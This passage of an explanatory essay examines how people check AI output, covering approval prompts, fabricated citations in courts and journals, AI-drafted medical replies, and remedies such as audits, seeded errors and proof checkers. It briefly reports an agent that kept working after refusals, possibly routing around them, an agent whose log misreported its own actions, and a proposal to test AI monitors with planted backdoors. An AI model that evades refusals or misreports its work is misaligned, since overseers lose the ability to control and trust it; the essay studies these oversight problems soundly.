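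We would expect these percentages if people judge plans but approve steps without checking them, but the percentages alone don't prove that this happens. Most commands are probably safe, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because they found a mistake.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and included one approval prompt for a plainly dangerous command in each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

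The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. That alone would not explain why they got worse, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. But people who click quickly may also be the ones who get through 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

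Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions, or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

### Rules written in advance

Someone who clicks through prompts in the middle of a job might make better decisions beforehand, with time to think. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, appointments and travel. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it.

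The participants were in three groups:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven that went beyond the task, after an AI model had let the other eight through.
- 35 people first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

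The group that wrote rules stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the AI model. The difference from the AI-model group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules were not especially permissive. Of the 140 rules, only ten were "allow" and 16 were "never". The other 114 were "ask", which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. Participants then mostly said yes, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group.

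The table shows how often people approved some of these actions when a prompt asked them to.

| Action beyond the task | Decided on everything | AI model filtered first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
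| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nearly everyone approved the telephone call, which looks harmless and even helpful. It is debatable whether that was an error, because Yan classed any action the task did not call for as overreach, but some participants may have been glad of the call. Approving the private messages is harder to defend. Participants had also said how they felt about some of the same actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said the assistant should never do something and then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. In 24 of those cases, they approved the action when prompted.

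Yan's experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved so much. One reason is that people who had written "never" rules did not see the prompts they would probably have refused, which raised the approval rate among the rest. But this doesn't fully explain it, because even counting the actions those rules blocked, 60% went ahead, more than in either other group. Perhaps the rule-writers felt they had already dealt with the risk. This is only a guess, but they felt no less in control than the others, despite being less protected.

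Yan assigned some of the later participants to the rule-writing group, not at random, though the result was similar without those participants. The study was also a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes, with nobody's real money or messages at stake.

### What makes people look less closely

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer.

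They looked more closely when an action seemed risky or strange. About 77% took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% over requests they did not expect. Several things had the opposite effect:

- *Familiarity.* A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.
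- *Volume.* The same interviewee said it was impossible to go through all the requests. About 42% sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's written reasoning because they were tired, short of time or faced with too much of it.
- *A good record.* Nearly a third watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable.
- *Deadlines.* One interviewee with three hours to deliver said he or she would read nothing, test the result and ship it.
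- *A contained environment.* Some paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage to anything else.

The sandbox is the best of these reasons because it limits the harm an action can do, but it doesn't make the agent's answers more accurate. For example, an agent confined to a single folder can still save wrong vitamin D levels there.

Read-only access has the same weakness. About 98% of respondents were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of permission. This makes sense if they are worried about damage to the computer, since reading can't delete a file. But the officer's error begins when her agent reads a survey and loses the unit. She would have no reason to refuse that request, and approving it, like approving any permission prompt, wouldn't show her whether the agent did the work correctly.

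Even after refusing a request, a supervisor may not know what the agent does instead. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

This survey, like all surveys, depends on people noticing their own behaviour. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said they knew perfectly well when checking was poor and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when very busy, they might not even realise it was happening. Only the second person described a lapse in the sense used here, and people are more likely to report the first kind of poor checking in a survey.

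### Do experienced users oversee less?

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study of its coding agent found that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often but did not intervene much more. Experienced users may be growing complacent, or they may be learning where their attention is useful.

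The interviews give some support to the second explanation. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers putting effort into instructions, limits and plans so they would have less to repair later. One developer described knowing what the agent nearly always gets right and what it doesn't. In Salerno's survey, half of respondents set limits in advance and 69% interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, although 40% also let them run with little monitoring.

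Setting limits can be a better use of time than answering an agent's prompts. A rule against deleting patient records works just as well when the supervisor is tired, as long as the software enforces it instead of relying on the agent to comply. But such rules are much less useful against permitted actions that give wrong results, and the developers who set them still had to rely on tests and skimming to catch those.

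So experienced users probably oversee agents differently, but not necessarily better. In the silent-defect experiment, people who often used agents caught no more defects than people who rarely did. Programming skill did seem to matter. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If that pattern holds, the officer would gain more from knowing about vitamin D units than from another year with her agent. Regular use of agents may even weaken the skills needed to check them. One regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues about getting rusty at coding because AI now wrote everything.

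## Where have unchecked routine steps failed in research, law and medicine?

Software projects record which files drew comments. Lawyers, doctors and scientists leave fewer traces of what they checked, so much of the evidence about their work consists of errors that someone found later. The largest share of that evidence concerns references, which took up only five minutes of the public health officer's hour.

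### Invented cases in court filings

A language model can hallucinate a reference, giving plausible names, a year and page numbers in the right format for a work that does not exist. The officer will not catch this if she spends her five minutes confirming that every entry has an author, a title and a date instead of looking for the work itself.

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, which takes the count from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) reported on its blog that the database listed 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

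The person who files a document is supposed to check it. In most of these cases, that person had no lawyer and may have been unable to judge any part of what the AI system wrote. Nothing suggests that these people read the argument closely and skipped only the references, so many of these cases probably involved little or no review.

Some lawyers also file invented cases, despite being trained to look cases up. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent precedent. Two senior High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, she may not have set out to use AI, and people can hardly decide how carefully to oversee an AI system if they don't notice they are using one.

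Court decisions seldom reveal how a lawyer divided the time between the argument and the references, so the evidence is indirect. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. In one case, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Such lawyers may have checked the reasoning and taken the references for granted, or they may have checked nothing and happened to have a good case.

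Some courts have imposed heavier penalties. After a California attorney relied on false cases and holdings in three filings, a federal judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, Law360 reports in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. AFP also quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned that such errors waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. A lawyer who thinks only about the client's case will therefore underestimate the harm a false reference can do.

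### Real cases that don't support the argument

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A quick search can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around invented quotations in a brief but left the false legal claims in place. Removing the marks suggests that the lawyer knew, or at least suspected, that the courts had not written those words. If so, the lawyer corrected the punctuation when they should have checked whether the brief described the law accurately.

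This problem persists even with better software. Some legal research tools search a collection of real documents before they answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. A lawyer who uses one and confirms that every case exists may consider the references checked, but the tool can still describe a real case wrongly.

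### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers provide better evidence than court decisions because researchers can scan a whole collection of papers instead of waiting for someone to complain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two largest scans. In one, Topaz and colleagues scanned about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold in three years.

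| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The other scan, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), estimated about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025 alone, across four collections of papers. This is far more than Topaz and colleagues found, but they counted the references they identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated the total. The studies also covered different collections. Both found that such references can get past journal editors or the moderators of preprint collections.

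The affected biomedical papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, while the papers in the scan averaged about 50 references. So most of the affected papers' reference lists were probably not wholly invented. If one of a paper's 50 references were false, a reviewer who looked up five at random would have only a 10% chance of picking it.

Fabricated references can mislead even readers who know the field. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference that gave the title and venue of a real publication but named none of its authors. The people it listed instead were all prominent in the field, so a reviewer who recognised their names might well have been reassured. The researchers checked 464 candidates by hand and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17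 in 2026. The researchers counted only references they could show to be fabricated, so there may have been more.

Experts on language models make the same mistake, though few people are better placed to know that these models invent references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three major conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 had at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of those were at the most recent conference.

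### What the reviewers were doing

Most readers of a scientific paper never report what they checked, but peer reviewers must write an assessment. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes GPTZero's scan of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The scan found 50 peer-reviewed submissions with at least one hallucinated reference that the reviewers had not flagged. GPTZero also reported more than 100 hallucinated references in papers published by NeurIPS, another leading conference. The company sells software for detecting such references, so it has an interest in finding them.

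Conferences of this kind usually assign at least three reviewers to a paper. If these 50 submissions were typical, about 150 reviewers assessed them without reporting the false references. The authors who read their own papers before submitting them did not report the false references either.

The 100 fabricated NeurIPS references studied in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) are the clearest case in these fields of errors in a routine part getting past people who reviewed the document. Many of the filings by people without lawyers had no such reviewer. The study raises the question of whether some types of fabrication exploit particular weaknesses in how reviewers behave, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers rarely look references up.

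Reviewers may be right not to check references. At the early 2026 rate in biomedicine, a reviewer would have to check 277 papers, on average, to find one with a fabricated reference. If each paper has 50 references and each reference takes one minute to look up, that would take about 230 hours. Most reviewers could do more good by spending those hours on the methods and results.

The authors have a much weaker excuse. They are supposed to have read the works they cite, so confirming that a work exists should take them almost no extra time. A false reference also suggests that nobody read a source for the claim, which may matter more than the reference itself. If an author cites an invented survey for vitamin D levels in care homes, the levels may be invented too.

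It is therefore often reasonable for reviewers to skip the references, but only if the authors have checked them. A reviewer who assumes this without grounds has lapsed.

### Replies to patients

Many clinics let patients message their doctors through an online portal. An AI system can draft the reply, which a doctor then edits and sends. Unlike a peer reviewer with a list of references, the doctor is clearly expected to read the whole draft.

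*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, by PC Med Project, summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the doctors' edits removed the errors before the messages were "sent". According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors dealt with the errors inadequately. If that range applies to each error, 65% to 75% of the doctors let it through.

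Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. That figure is high partly because each doctor had four chances to miss an error. A doctor who caught 70% of errors would still have a 76% chance of missing at least one of the four. The 65% to 75% range is the better measure of how well the doctors checked.

Doctors might perform better in their own practice than in the experiment, where no real patients were at risk and the doctors did not know the patients' histories. But more than a fifth of the experiment's drafts contained an error. If errors are rarer in practice, the prevalence effect suggests that doctors will miss a larger share of them.

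The experiment shows that doctors often fail to correct errors in drafts they are asked to review. It does not show that they neglected the routine parts, because the researchers did not compare how closely the doctors read different parts of a reply. Some may have read every word without knowing that a statement was wrong.

### Rejecting a draft and correcting one

Doctors often reject or edit the replies that AI systems draft for patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health workers in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the AI system raised the share from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reported that clinicians in trials in real clinics used few drafts and had to edit nearly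 all the ones they used.

Low use of the drafts is some evidence against complacency, since people who reject four out of five are making choices. But they may reject a draft because it is too long or the tone is wrong, and accept one that reads well but contains a mistake. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health workers rated replies by GPT-3.5 and by doctors. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but there was no significant difference in accuracy, so good writing is a poor reason to skip checking the facts.

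Checking can also use up the time that AI was supposed to save. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would spend writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A doctor with a full inbox has a reason to edit less.

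One routine step is working out who sent the message. A parent may write from a teenager's account, and the reply should not reveal anything the teenager told the doctor in confidence. In a study by Tse and colleagues, which the same systematic review describes, GPT-4 identified such senders only 76% of the time, but it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. To decide how closely to check this step, doctors need to know both how often the AI system misidentifies the sender and how often it reveals a confidence.

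### Visit notes and transcripts

AI systems can also transcribe a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, which are harder to check than replies to patients. A patient's message stays on the screen beside the draft reply, but a conversation is over by the time the note appears. If the patient said "my chest hurts when I climb stairs" and the note mentions only chest pain, the doctor has to remember the missing words or go back to a recording.

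Studies of such notes can measure how often the AI system makes errors or how often doctors correct them, and neither number can replace the other. The errors that remain in patients' records depend on both:

share of notes still wrong = share of drafts wrong × (1 − share of errors corrected).

In one hypothetical clinic, the AI system makes an error in 10% of its drafts and doctors correct 40% of those errors, so 6% of the finished notes are wrong. In another, the AI system makes an error in 6% of its drafts and doctors sign everything unread, so 6% of the finished notes are also wrong. An inspector who read only the finished notes could not tell which clinic had a problem with oversight.

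Counting edits also doesn't show whether doctors would have noticed a wrong dose. The doctors in the first clinic might change half of the drafts, mostly to shorten them or replace a phrase they dislike. According to the scoping review, studies of patient messages commonly measure how much of the text clinicians changed.

Researchers have to compare the AI system's unedited drafts with recordings to measure its errors. They can measure how well doctors check the drafts by planting known errors, as Biro and colleagues did. A signature on a note does not show that the draft was accurate or that the doctor checked it, because doctors have to sign whether or not they have read the note.

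### Screening and copying in systematic reviews

A systematic review follows a fixed and unusually explicit procedure to gather all the research on a question, and often combines the results. The officer's vitamin D report is a small version of one. Researchers search databases, screen the results for relevant studies, copy out the figures and analyse them. AI can help with screening and copying, but a person can find errors more easily in one of these steps than in the other.

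In a hypothetical review, a search returns 5,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant. The AI system keeps 1,000 and discards 4,000. If it keeps an irrelevant paper, the next reader will probably notice. But it also discards three of the relevant papers, and nobody will read those.

To check the screening, a researcher reads 200 of the discarded papers, chosen at random. This sample has only about a 14% chance of including any of the three missing papers, so the researcher most likely finds nothing wrong and concludes that the screening works. But finding no errors in 200 papers shows only that the error rate among discarded papers is probably below 1.5%, which still allows for up to about 60 missing papers, more than the 47 that the review found.

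Overall accuracy is just as misleading here. An AI system that discarded all 5,000 papers would classify 99% of them correctly. The useful figure is the share of relevant papers that a system keeps, which in this example is 47 out of 50, or 94%. To measure it, somebody has to know which papers are relevant, for example from an earlier review that people screened by hand.

Copying errors are easier to find. Suppose the AI system copies ten figures from each of the 47 papers and gets 2% of the 470 figures wrong. A researcher who checks 50 of the figures against the papers has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Each check is quick because the researcher already knows which paper to open.

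The researcher might still be wrong to spend all the available time checking copied figures only because errors turn up there. Three missing papers could matter more than nine wrong figures if the papers report large trials with unusual results. A slightly wrong figure from a small trial may not matter at all. In the retracted blood pressure papers described earlier, however, copying the wrong kind of figure gave some trials far too much weight.

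### A wrong sign in three mathematics papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

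A sign error, such as writing a plus where a minus belongs, is a mechanical mistake, but it can invalidate a proof. For example, if an argument needs two quantities to cancel, the wrong sign may make them add instead.

Papers varied in how much they were checked before publication. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results came with a complete, computer-checked proof. The withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no such proof, since a computer would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A person edited one paper, on the Riemann zeta function, but for readability. Constantin also mentions a mathematician who doubted that all the results had been properly checked.

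This was not clearly a lapse, however, because OpenAI had warned that some of the results without a computer-checked proof could have issues and promised to correct them quickly. The warning served the same purpose as the note "units not checked" on the cover of the officer's report.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated reference. Counting the three withdrawals, OpenAI changed or removed 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within days. Such repairs are normal in mathematical research, and an OpenAI spokesperson called the process iterative.

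A single error caused all three withdrawals, so they are weak evidence of how often the model gets a sign wrong, but they show how much can depend on one line. Other papers in the release also build on one another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers (whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) uses two others from the release. If readers split up such papers and each checks only one, they need to know which results the other papers rely on.

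### Which failures come to light

These cases are skewed towards errors that are easy to detect. Anyone can discover a fabricated reference by searching for the work, and opposing lawyers in court have a strong reason to do so. Gene symbols that a spreadsheet had turned into dates were also easy to find once researchers wrote a program to look for them. A wrong unit or a missing qualification in a doctor's note can't be found by a similar search.

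Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs that cite invented cases and another 100 that misdescribe real ones. Courts catch 90 of the first group but only five of the second. Someone who relied on the record of caught errors would conclude that invented cases were 18 times as common, and might tell lawyers to spend their time confirming that cases exist.

Charlotin openly describes the limits of his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It is not meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court, and it cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations. The number of cases could rise because people check less, more people use AI, or judges have learned to look for hallucinated material. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said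 they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, so greater use probably explains some of the increase.

The counts of scientific papers avoid part of this problem because they include papers in which nobody had reported an error. They still cover only one kind of error, so they can show that references are getting worse, but not that authors or reviewers neglect references more than anything else.

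A fairer test would use papers with one known error in the references and another in the analysis, and count how often reviewers catch each. The two errors would have to be about equally easy to find for someone who looked. ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers could start with the submissions in which GPTZero found false references and check whether the same reviewers caught mistakes in the calculations or missed those too.

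## What brings scrutiny back to the neglected parts?

The public health officer might miss a wrong unit because she never looked, looked without noticing, or misread what she saw. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others, and every remedy takes time she could spend on something else.

### Proposals for keeping people in the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects remedies from research on automation and applies them to AI agents. It starts from Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it, which the paper phrases as "oversight degrades the overseer".

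They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing plans like that, even if no developer intended it. People would then check those plans even less.

Their proposals fall into six groups. The last column gives the failure that each group seems most likely to address.

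| Group | Examples | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view before you see the agent's; say what evidence would change your mind | Misreading |
| Decision design | Limit what the agent may do unasked; review related actions as one batch | Never looking |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant errors; audit past decisions; track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | Never looking, not noticing |
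| Training | Do the task regularly without AI; learn which errors to expect | Misreading |
| Scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Not noticing |
| Role design | Choose overseers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving | All three |

Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits have the advantage of working even if the overseer doesn't realise that her attention has slipped. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work to improve their measured performance instead of their checking.

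They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. Nor do they expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong too and no interface cures the fatigue of a long shift.

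This is a position paper without experiments of its own, so the case for each proposal depends on evidence from elsewhere.

### Random audits

The officer has never checked her conversions, so she doesn't know how often they are wrong. She can find out with a random audit. She lists the conversions in past reports, picks some by lottery, and compares each with the original survey. If she picked only the figures that looked odd, she would miss errors that look normal, such as 40 ng/mL.

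Suppose she checks 100 conversions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100. For p = 3%, that is

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5%. She can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of items checked. If she instead finds two errors, her best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

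An audit is better at showing that a part needs checking than at showing that it doesn't. Under the allocation formula described earlier, the officer could skip the conversions only if their error rate was below about 0.1%, and 100 clean results cannot establish a rate that low. But two errors in 100 would be strong evidence that she should stop skipping them.

Colleagues can share the auditing. If 50 officers use the same conversion tool and each spends a couple of minutes auditing two conversions, together they get a sample of 100. They would need a new sample when the tool changed, since the old one would come from a tool they no longer use.

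Auditors miss errors too. If an auditor notices only 70% of errors, 100 clean results provide about as much evidence as 70 perfect checks, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3% to about 4.3%. Making the audit a separate job would help. In the flight simulations, people with nothing else to do caught the machine's failures easily.

### Seeded errors

Airports have long used threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. As Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it, software adds prerecorded x-ray images of threats, such as bombs, to images of passengers' bags. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get frequent feedback, which they would rarely get from real bombs. Airports also use the results to measure how well screeners detect threats.

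The prevalence effect suggests how much planting errors might help. In the laboratory search for tools described earlier, making targets ten times as common cut the share that people missed from 30% to 16%. An overseer who improved as much would catch nearly half of the real errors she used to miss, but she would also have to handle about nine planted errors for every real one.

The airport evidence doesn't establish that gain. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the reliability and validity of threat projection data as poorly researched and unconfirmed. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, add that some projected images look artificial. A screener who has learned to spot a badly pasted gun may get a high score without being better at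 finding real guns.

The officer's manager could plant errors in a set of reports to estimate how many real ones the officer misses. Suppose the manager plants ten wrong units, and the officer finds eight of them along with four real ones. If she finds 80% of the real errors too, there were probably five, and one is still there. But this estimate also works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The manager would learn almost nothing about how many wrong units the officer misses by planting spelling mistakes.

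*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader test for companies that develop advanced AI. It reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and that AI monitors filter much of what people see. The paper therefore suggests that companies plant flaws, such as code changes containing backdoors, across all of the agents' activity and measure the share that neither monitors nor people catch.

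Planting flaws across all of an agent's work would reveal failures that a test of the reviewers alone would miss. Suppose monitors pass 60% of the planted flaws to reviewers, who recognise 70% of those. Testing only the reviewers would give a score of 70%, but the company catches only 42% of the flaws. The planted flaws also test whether anyone looks at the work, while planted threats in baggage screening mainly test whether screeners notice things, since they have to look at every bag.

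Planted errors also carry a risk that projected bombs don't, because a unit error that somebody forgot to remove could change the region's decision. The manager should plant errors in a copy of the report, or have software remove them before anyone can use the report.

### Changing what the overseer sees

An overseer who writes down her own answer first is less likely to accept the AI system's answer just because it is there. The officer might write that care home residents get little sun, so she expects their average vitamin D level to be below 20 ng/mL. The report's figure of 30.8, which looks acceptable on its own, would then surprise her.

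Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that made people think for themselves reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked those designs least. The method suits conclusions better than routine steps, because the only way to form an independent view of a unit conversion is to do it, and if the officer did that for every figure, she would have little need for the AI system.

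Highlighting takes less effort. The AI system could mark the passages it is unsure of, and the officer could read those closely. But this fails if the system is confident and wrong. In the study by Xu and colleagues, for example, a model's confidence did not indicate which of its answers about deception were right. Highlighting can also make the unmarked passages look safe. To study this risk, CASRA (2025), a Swiss aviation security research centre, designed an eye-tracking experiment to measure how much automatic highlighting helps screeners when it marks a real threat and whether they do worse when it misses one. An office should test its own highlighting in both situations.

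Highlighting facts that don't depend on the model's confidence would be safer. For example, ordinary software could compare the unit recorded from each survey with the unit in the table and mark every mismatch in red. This would not help if the AI system recorded the same wrong unit in both places.

Links from claims to sources make checking easier for someone who might otherwise not bother. They should lead to the original evidence, not to the AI system's account of it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed this, although it had added only two. A link to the log would have reinforced the participant's false belief.

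A team can also review the neglected parts separately. Reviewers on GitHub commented on tests almost as often as on production code when a pull request contained only tests or only production code, so an office might schedule ten minutes for conversions alone. This approach is promising but untested, because nobody randomly assigned the reviewers to separate sessions. The person checking the conversions would also need the original surveys, or they might approve a wrong column heading because every number beneath it matched.

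### Where to stop an agent

An agent can pause during a task and ask somebody to confirm its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to put these confirmation points. They first watched eight people supervise agents that reported only at the end. When something was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that error onward.

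A check after every step would avoid most of that repetition but interrupt people constantly. The researchers' model compares the possible next stopping points by the time they would take. In simplified form, this is

time to confirm + chance of an error × time to find it and redo the work + expected time for the rest.

The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the quickest schedule. In an example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two. The model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth steps.

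In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each task once with the model's confirmation points and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task about 4.5% slower when it came late.

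Participants' views of which tasks were routine did not match how reliably the agent performed them. One participant wanted frequent checks when the agent planned a trip but only a final check when it added groceries to a cart, and many considered shopping trivial. Yet the agent's steps were least reliable in shopping, at 87.5%, compared with 91% in image editing and 93% in the game. The model scheduled checks according to these rates rather than how important the task felt.

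Zhou and colleagues measured time, not the share of errors people caught. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look closely. The model also treats every step before an approved one as correct. If the officer's agent paused after extracting the figures and she approved "40 ng/mL", she would never return to that figure under the model. A confirmation point would help her more if it showed each figure beside the original line from the survey.

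### Proofs that nobody has to read

Sometimes a machine can check the routine steps completely. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to every line, however rare errors are or however dull the proof is. None of the three OpenAI manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error came with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker.

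People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is to state it for all "natural numbers", but that version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

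Lean would accept that statement as properly written but reject any attempted proof. People can therefore discover that a statement is too strong when they fail to prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. For example, somebody could prove that the officer's program always produces a positive number, which would be true even if the program converted every unit wrongly.

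The Xena post reports that 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who assumed it did would be mistaken.

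Reading a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement is a few lines long, but it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a wrong definition might well have made it false.

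### Verifying 123 software libraries

Proof checkers can also verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects.

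The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read, so a machine has to check them.

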